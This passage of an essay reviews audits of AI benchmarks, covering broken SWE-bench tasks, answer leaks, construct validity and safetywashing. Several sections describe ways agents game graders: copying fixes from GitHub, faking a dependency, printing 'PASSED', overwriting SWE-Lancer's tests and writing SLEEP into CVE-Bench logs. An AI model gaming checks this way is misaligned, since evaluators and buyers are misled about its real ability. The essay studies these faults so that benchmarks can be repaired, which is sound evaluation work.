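Later models scored above 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026, and DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 95.0%. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. The flawed tasks were therefore not all impossible, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of them as "extremely difficult or impossible". A model might guess the name `get_annotation`, a natural choice for a Python programmer, or it might have memorized it from a leaked answer.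 The 83.6% figure is the most a model could score without lucky guesses or leaked answers.

### Why the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks

The 59.4% flaw rate among the 138 audited tasks can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark, where it would mean 297 flawed tasks. OpenAI picked those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and a test that rejects correct patches can cause such failures. Flawed tasks were therefore more likely to be picked, so the audit is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

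The other 362 tasks could also have faults, especially weak tests, because a task whose tests accept a wrong patch looks the same as one the model has solved. So 82 is the minimum number of faulty tasks among the 500, and estimating the total requires checking the rest.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) of Purdue University used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find over-strict tests, which reject correct fixes. They gave both models the description and tests for every task and asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix a competent developer might reasonably write. They flagged a task only when both models answered no. When they first checked the method on tasks that people had already judged, it caught 89% of the 112 tasks with known over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the 94 good ones.

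On the full benchmark, the two models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions solved. This concentration among tasks that AI agents fail is why OpenAI's 59.4% is unrepresentative.

To check whether the flagged requirements affected results, Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. This time, 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed on those. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

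That is an upper limit, because some of the patches may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. One of the judges also loosened the tests, so the two steps are not independent. The 23% figure is more reliable than the 12 points, though both methods were validated only on fairly clear cases.

Weak tests push scores in the opposite direction. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified, corrected a fault in how the grader read the results, and found 169 wrong patches that had passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used tougher tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 20%. The submission with the highest original score, 78.8%, dropped from first place to fifth. Tougher tests can themselves be too strict, and *SWE-ABS* had to correct its own on 53 tasks. (Whether a project's maintainers would want the code that does pass is another matter, and the title of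 METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the answer.)

The two kinds of error can't be expected to cancel out, because the strict tests lower the score of a model that writes unusual but correct patches, while the weak tests raise the score of one that writes careless patches.

### Leaked answers

Contamination means that a model was trained on a test's items or answers. SWE-bench Verified is very exposed to it because the code, discussions and release notes of the projects it draws on are all public, and AI companies train their models on public code.

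To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, trying different approaches over up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific information about the task they revealed. Because GPT-5 had access to the real fix, another judge checked that it had not revealed too much itself. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so the results show that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to scores.

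Contamination can also help a model pass over-strict tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows it recalling that Django, the software it was fixing, had added such a parameter at around version 4.1. A human expert on Django might have remembered the same thing, so this is hardly cheating. But a model without that memory could have written an equally good fix and failed.

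*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found the same problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two coding benchmarks older than SWE-bench. Models did much better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easy ones.

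An agent with internet access can look up an answer during the test without having memorized it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model passed 351 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with fixes copied word for word from GitHub. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those 351 tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score, although some of that difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

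Blocking the internet left some agents unable to download a software component they needed, so they built a fake one outside their patch. The old grader accepted the fake because it ran in the same workspace the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues also showed that an agent could get full marks without editing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". They now copy each patch into a clean workspace before grading it.

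### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to replace SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and people wrote a fuller specification for each task. OpenAI recommended it in the same February post that retired Verified, but the recommendation lasted less than five months. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI announced the results of a second audit.

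OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two reviews. In one review, AI agents investigated each task, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

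Neither figure counts any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers knew that they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them quicker to find something wrong, although they were supposed to reach their own judgment before reading the automated analysis.

The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With $N$ tasks, $P$ passes and $B$ broken tasks, a model can avoid passing broken tasks only by using up its failures on them, so the number of broken tasks it passed must be at least

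$$B - (N - P).$$

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model passed $200 - 144 = 56$ of the tasks the agents counted as broken, or $249 - 144 = 105$ of those the engineers counted. The true number would be higher if the model also failed some of the sound tasks.

Weak tests, which make a task too easy to pass, explain some of these passes. The agents named weak tests as the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers did so in about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of the tasks with weak tests, it also passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault by the agents' count, and at least 36 by the engineers'.

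The model may have passed by guessing the missing details, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code, or because it had seen the fixes in training or found them during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some of the tasks. Determining how much each explanation contributes would require examining the individual passes.

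### An auditor that is also a competitor

OpenAI sells coding models, and both audits discredited tests on which a competitor was ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 had the 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accused OpenAI of a double standard for disowning the test just after another rival, Grok 4.5, overtook the company, and the headline quotes a complaint that a sore loser was changing the exam paper.

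Other groups have since checked the same tests, and their findings mostly agree with OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues' auditing program, which had no access to OpenAI's post, also reported major faults in the pylint task and the SymPy task in SWE-bench Verified. There are several counts for SWE-Bench Pro, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Tasks, out of 731 |
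|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 (34.1%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests stricter than the specification | 258 (35.3%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 480 (65.7%) |

Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be good, so they could not measure their method's false alarm rate there. Datacurve, another interested party because it is behind a competing test called DeepSWE, also had a model check SWE-Bench Pro's grading on a small sample of 30 random tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the grader rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

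Dan and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence, because they work at Scale AI and Reflection AI and were repairing SWE-Bench Pro for its own makers, who would have preferred it to be sound. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. In 141 tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. Not all 480 changes mean that the old task gave wrong grades, since about half dealt with the grading software or the test environment, and some of those just stopped the grader from running unnecessary tests.

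Where they could, the engineers added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. In one task, a program that lists the applications on a Mac had to report "Sample" for an application stored as "Sample.app". The original instructions did not say to drop the ending, and every earlier run had failed. After the engineers added that requirement, all five systems tested solved the task.

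Claude Opus 5 fails only four of the 642 remaining tasks, a score of 99.4%. The failures that had seemed to show the limits of coding models were therefore largely due to flaws in the test. However, the repaired test is easier in one respect, because it includes information that models previously had to guess, and Dan and colleagues cannot rule out that models memorized the fixes during training.

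OpenAI's main finding therefore holds up, but its conflict of interest still affects which tests are audited and when. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks in its first audit by looking at what its own model failed, and a competitor's model would have produced a somewhat different list. OpenAI also has less reason to look hard at a test on which it leads. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish the labels for individual tasks from either audit, so outsiders can check its examples but not its totals.

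### Faults outside coding

Many audits focus on coding tests because anyone can run the grader, but these tests may be better than most. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken test environments and bad grading. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding and 13.2% for mathematics, but 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety and alignment. In safety benchmarks, about half of the faults were in the grading, which often relies on another model to score answers.

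The agent makes mistakes too. People who reviewed 56 of its major findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the review is weak evidence of the agent's accuracy on medical questions in general. Even so, a hospital that hears of a 95% score on a medical benchmark should ask whether anyone has checked the answer key.

Checking benchmarks for faults has become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a similar auditing tool that found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. Its creators confirmed all 12, some of which made tasks impossible to solve. Using the tool on 50 complicated biology tasks cost less than $15.

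### Checklists and audit trails

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried to help benchmark makers catch these faults before release. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for tests of AI agents, which take many steps and use tools to complete a task. It has three parts:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
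- Outcome validity: the grader passes the agent if, and only if, it has completed the task.
- Reporting: the makers publish their data and code, explain known weaknesses, and give statistical uncertainty and sensible baselines.

They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

τ-bench includes customer-service requests that an airline agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. For these requests, the grader checked only that the booking records stayed the same, so a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive without the password. It could then score 100% by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Other faults made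 scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one of the benchmark's attacks, the agent sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The grader only looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Other benchmark makers have started to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist's three parts and notes that it has no human researchers to compare with.

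A checklist can't guarantee that people do each check well. One item is whether people have verified the test cases, and Zhu and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as an example of how to do this, though they criticize the benchmark for weak tests. Seven months later, OpenAI reported that its three reviewers per task had missed dozens of tests that were too strict.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a leaderboard would have to report, alongside the scores, how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a second score for that part.

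The second score, which excludes broken tasks, would be the most useful piece of information. For example, a model that scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro passed 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 of those tasks are broken, the model passed between 387 and all 531 of the others, so its score on them could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. Anyone with a list of the broken tasks and the model's individual results could calculate the exact figure in minutes, but the public has only the overall score.

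The companies know about some of these problems. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced the model, mentioning evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis no longer uses either test, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Private benchmarks avoid some leaks because their answers aren't online, but they are even harder to check. The GPT-5.5 announcement also reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model, without explaining what was in the test or how anyone had vetted it. Ganhotra wants the same audit trail for these tests. A company could let an outside reviewer inspect a private test without publishing the questions, and a buyer with a large enough contract could insist on such a review.

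## Testing whether benchmarks measure what their names say

A benchmark can have a correct answer key, a sound grader and no leaked answers, and still measure something other than what its name suggests. This is harder to check than an answer key because there is no definitive measure of "reasoning" to compare the scores with. One solution, borrowed from psychology, is to compare tests with one another. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other.

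### Separating the concept from the method

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different concepts. Campbell and Fiske wrote that a test's scores reflect both the concept and the method used to measure it. In an early study they cite, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, probably because raters who admired a teacher gave high marks for everything.

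Campbell and Fiske's solution is to measure several concepts by several methods and correlate all the results in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below has two concepts and two methods. Each number is the correlation between models' scores on two tests, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A higher bias score means less bias.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Bias, multiple choice | Reasoning, written answers |
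|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.55 | | |
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Bias, written answers | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Tests of the same concept by different methods should correlate well above zero, and they do, at 0.60 for reasoning and 0.35 for bias. These correlations should also be higher than those between tests that share neither concept nor method (0.20 for reasoning and 0.15 for bias), and they are. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between tests of different concepts that use the same method (0.55 for reasoning and 0.50 for bias). The reasoning correlation is slightly above that level, but the bias correlation is below it.

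The problem with the multiple-choice bias test is that it correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice reasoning test than with the other bias test. Its scores probably depend on skill at multiple choice rather than on reasoning, because its correlation with the written reasoning test is only 0.20.

Campbell and Fiske also required that, when three or more concepts are tested, any two that are closely related under one method be closely related under another.

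Many psychological tests did badly on these comparisons. In one animal study, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by a different apparatus. The approach is nearly seventy years old and, as Marsh notes, still highly cited.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to 56 AI benchmarks. Seventeen test capabilities, which the researchers sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 test safety, under seven labels: bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour, detection of unsafe content, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The researchers ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark.

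They could not fill in a table like the one above because nobody has built a set of AI benchmarks that tests every concept with every method. Few benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a reference for the others. So they read what each benchmark's makers said it measured, gave similar benchmarks the same label, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label agreed more than benchmarks with different labels.

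The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the middle-ranked one, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, scores depended too much on how models formatted their answers. For example, the researchers told models to answer questions from the bAbI benchmark with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got these wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. The researchers found the formatting problems by comparing their rankings with an earlier set of published results. Only three models appeared in both sets, so this check could have missed similar problems elsewhere.

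For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores how far apart their scores are. If there are $n$ models and no ties, and $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s ranks on the two benchmarks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{m} d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one benchmark, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another. Four of them rank one place differently on the second, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the rank correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

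Rankings leave out a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item. In the simplest version, if model $m$ has ability $\theta_m$ and item $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, the probability of a correct answer is

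$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula in two ways. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and used both versions to predict them. To grade the predictions they used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The result for each pair is the change in AUC:

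$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{two abilities}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{one ability}}.$$

If you split a spelling test in half and treated the halves as two benchmarks, the change should be about zero, because a second ability would not help to predict anything. A larger change suggests that two benchmarks measure different things.

### Which labels hold together

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that looks fair on one bias benchmark may look unfair on another. The analysis of individual answers also found more disagreement among safety benchmarks. For benchmarks with the same label, the average change in AUC was 0.032 for safety and 0.012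 for capabilities.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. With summarization excluded, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks with the same label. The table shows the change in AUC for two pairs of labels.

| Benchmarks compared | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
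| Knowledge with reasoning | 0.011 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge benchmark. A company that publishes a reasoning score and a knowledge score may be publishing much the same information twice.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measured different things, as their designers intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses every request would get full marks on a refusal test. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The change in AUC was also larger than for any other pair of labels.

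This doesn't quite prove that they are two separate traits. The version with one ability was bound to predict badly here, because it cannot represent two benchmarks where scores on one rise as scores on the other fall. Both kinds of benchmark might mostly reflect how readily a model refuses. A buyer would still want both scores, since a model that always refuses or never refuses could look perfect on one of them.

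### Scores that depend on the format

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a real trait of models, their gender scores on different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than their gender and race scores on the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation across benchmarks was at most 0.28.

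They also tested the effect of format on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they recorded whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format: multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, or free text graded by a model. They then used both to predict how strongly the pair's scores correlated. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

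These coefficients are hard to interpret, though, because format and concept overlap heavily in this group. Only refusal benchmarks used a model as the grader, and all of them did except SGBench's multiple-choice test. A strong effect of "format" could therefore partly be the difference between refusal and everything else. The SGBench test did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but that is a single case. The comparison of gender and race scores is better evidence that a benchmark's design affects its results.

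### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks were labeled correctly, including BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at recognizing when information is missing.

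To test a label, the researchers calculated a relabelling statistic. If $\rho_j$ is BBQ's correlation with benchmark $j$, the statistic is

$$R = \text{mean}_{j \in \text{reasoning}}\,|\rho_j| \;-\; \text{mean}_{j \in \text{bias}}\,|\rho_j|.$$

A positive result means BBQ is closer to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks. BBQ's accuracy score gave a result of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). For comparison, the same test was run on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, against three capability labels. The results were between −0.62 and −0.52, so OR-Bench's own label fit better than any of the three.

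Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge, with a statistic of 0.14. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they score worse the more their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows about real pay gaps may therefore score worse. This result is a little less convincing than the one for BBQ, because the researchers chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing its high correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the same data, whereas their suspicion about BBQ came from earlier research.

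The result for BBQ matters because AI companies rely on the benchmark. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result they reported.

Much of BBQ's similarity to a reasoning test may come from its "disambiguated" items, in which the text does supply the answer. Desai and colleagues averaged these with the ambiguous items. An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found that scores on the disambiguated items had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous items. BBQ's creators had included the disambiguated items as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result.

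### Safety scores that track general capability

Ren and colleagues looked for what they called "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language into a capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This score captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then correlated it with results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

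| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

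Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked model capability. The models tested are old, so the individual figures may have changed, but Desai and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in newer models. The benchmarks they used for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts (the average difference in correlation was 0.04).

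The choice of metric alone can cause this. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a popular way to measure it is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 50% confident in every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and gets 90% right. But the first has a Brier score of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the second has a better score of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, since lower is better. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a metric that isolates calibration error correlated with it at 0.20.

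A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be valid, since more capable models may really be less prone to misconceptions. But a company can then raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, so a higher score is poor evidence that its safety work succeeded. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. Randomly generated safety scores, for example, would have no correlation with capability.

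### Many-sided concepts and general ability

Two bias benchmarks could also both be valid and still agree only weakly, because bias may have many aspects. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another, and this doesn't make it invalid.

The "bias" benchmarks measure very different things. Some penalize any difference in how a model treats two groups. Another rewards models for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it, so a model could easily do well on one kind and badly on the other. The researchers' instructions to models for that benchmark also said it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic, which may have distorted the results further. The weak correlations therefore show that a company can't report one benchmark's result as "bias" and expect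 it to stand in for the others, but they don't prove that any of the benchmarks is badly made. The review of 445 benchmark papers found that nearly half of the definitions were contested, so this problem probably extends well beyond bias.

Strong agreement can also mislead. If you gave spelling and arithmetic tests to children aged five to fifteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even though spelling and arithmetic are different skills. The models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at most things. The researchers did not adjust their comparisons for this general ability and suggest that future work should.

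Campbell and Fiske had seen the same difficulty in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. One analysis attributed 61% of the consistent variation in scores to a general factor. This factor could have been real competence from working in industry or skill at multiple-choice tests, and they thought nobody could tell which without more varied tests.

In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate models' ability from their size, using the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns accounted for each model's number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

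Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations. The standard version found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns considers this factor a stand-in for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This version has no dominant factor, but two large ones (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). The tasks most closely tied to these factors roughly involve simple counting and parsing, common-sense understanding of language, and keeping track of several steps.

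This is a sensible way to set up the problem, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker than it looks. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 100%. Rescaling alone, without size, produced factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling, not the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity. The new model also predicted results on unseen tasks better than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

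It is still unclear whether reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in AI models. Comparing models of similar size would be a better test. For now, benchmarks named for reasoning or knowledge do little to distinguish the two.

Desai and colleagues' other results hold up fairly well. When they analyzed models released before October 2024 separately from later ones, eight of the nine main results held in both groups. The OR-Bench result was in the same direction but was too uncertain with only half the models. Using a different model as the grader for four of the benchmarks changed very little. They have published all their data, so the makers of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

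### Audits that edit the questions

Another kind of audit needs only one benchmark. The auditor edits the items and checks how the score changes. Rewording a question or relabelling its options shouldn't change the score much, but changing the meaning so that a different answer is right should. These audits take few resources and produce the kind of documented evidence that regulators increasingly ask for.

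Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran one on five safety benchmarks and kept a record of everything that went wrong. They measured the average change in score from edits to the format ($\Delta_{\text{format}}$), the wording ($\Delta_{\text{wording}}$) and the meaning ($\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$), ignoring whether the score went up or down. They then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{meaning}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{format}},\ \Delta_{\text{wording}},\ 0.01)}.$$

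If changing a question's meaning moves the score by 0.40, and the larger of the other two effects is 0.04, the ratio is 10. A high ratio suggests that the model responds to the question's meaning rather than its appearance. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

Software faults can produce an impressive but meaningless ratio. One of Li and colleagues' programs was meant to relabel the answer options in TruthfulQA and BBQ, but it stored the new labels where the grader didn't read them. The grader received the original question every time, so the score would have appeared perfectly stable. An earlier check had found that fewer than 2% of these edits failed, but it covered a different part of the code.

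In another case, the program that extracted a model's answers to TruthfulQA could read only 44% of them and marked the other 56% wrong. When an edit changed how the model phrased its answers, the program could read more or fewer of them, so the score changed even if the model's choices had not.

Li and colleagues introduced one fault while repairing another. Their new grader for ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, searched for "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the grader gave the same default answer. As a result, edits to format and wording had exactly zero effect on the score, while edits to meaning seemed to change it by 0.2, but only because the correct answer had changed. The formula gave a ratio of 20, even though the grader's answers barely depended on the model's output.

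BBQ caused a different problem, which no software repair could fix. Swapping the people in a BBQ question shouldn't change a fair model's behaviour, so a perfectly fair model gets a ratio of zero. But a zero doesn't show that a model is fair, because a broken benchmark or a model that guesses could also produce one. Qwen 2.5, one of the two models tested, showed no change at all on BBQ, but it got only 34% of the questions right, when guessing would get 33%.

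Li and colleagues drew up six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it, such as confirming that edits reach the grader and that the model does better than guessing. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. The lack of a full pass is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks. Both models' results on TruthfulQA passed every check that was in place.

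The study is also small, with two models of 7 billion parameters, 200 items per benchmark and a single run. It shows that these faults can occur in a real audit, but not how common they are in other audits. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the result that readers would have seen and how much the repair changed it. Their own log includes a reversed answer key for the stereotyping benchmark CrowS-Pairs. The model Mistral had chosen the stereotype almost every time, but the reversed key gave it a score of 0.99, which indicated near-perfect fairness.

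## How scores become rankings and claims of quality

Many of the faults that auditors find in benchmarks affect every model. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, all the scores are inaccurate, but the best model may still come first. Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, builds the best defence of benchmarks on this point. He argues that a model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another, but that models often rank in the same order on both.

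### The evidence from image recognition

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt lists many of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including narrow research goals, gaming and the exploitation of the workers who label the data, and says "All of this is true." But he points out that benchmarks drove progress even though researchers broke the rules of statistics by putting test sets online and reusing them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers rankings their main scientific product.

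Since the earliest shared datasets, scores on one dataset have failed to carry over to another. Around 1960, two researchers at Bell Labs had 50 people handwrite letters and digits, and converted the characters to punch cards that other laboratories could order by mail. One method had a reported accuracy of 78.4% on hand-printed characters, but got 19.6% when the Bell Labs researchers reproduced it and tested it on their own cards, as Orr and Kang (2024) recount in *AI as a Sport*. The shared cards did let laboratories compare their methods on the same data.

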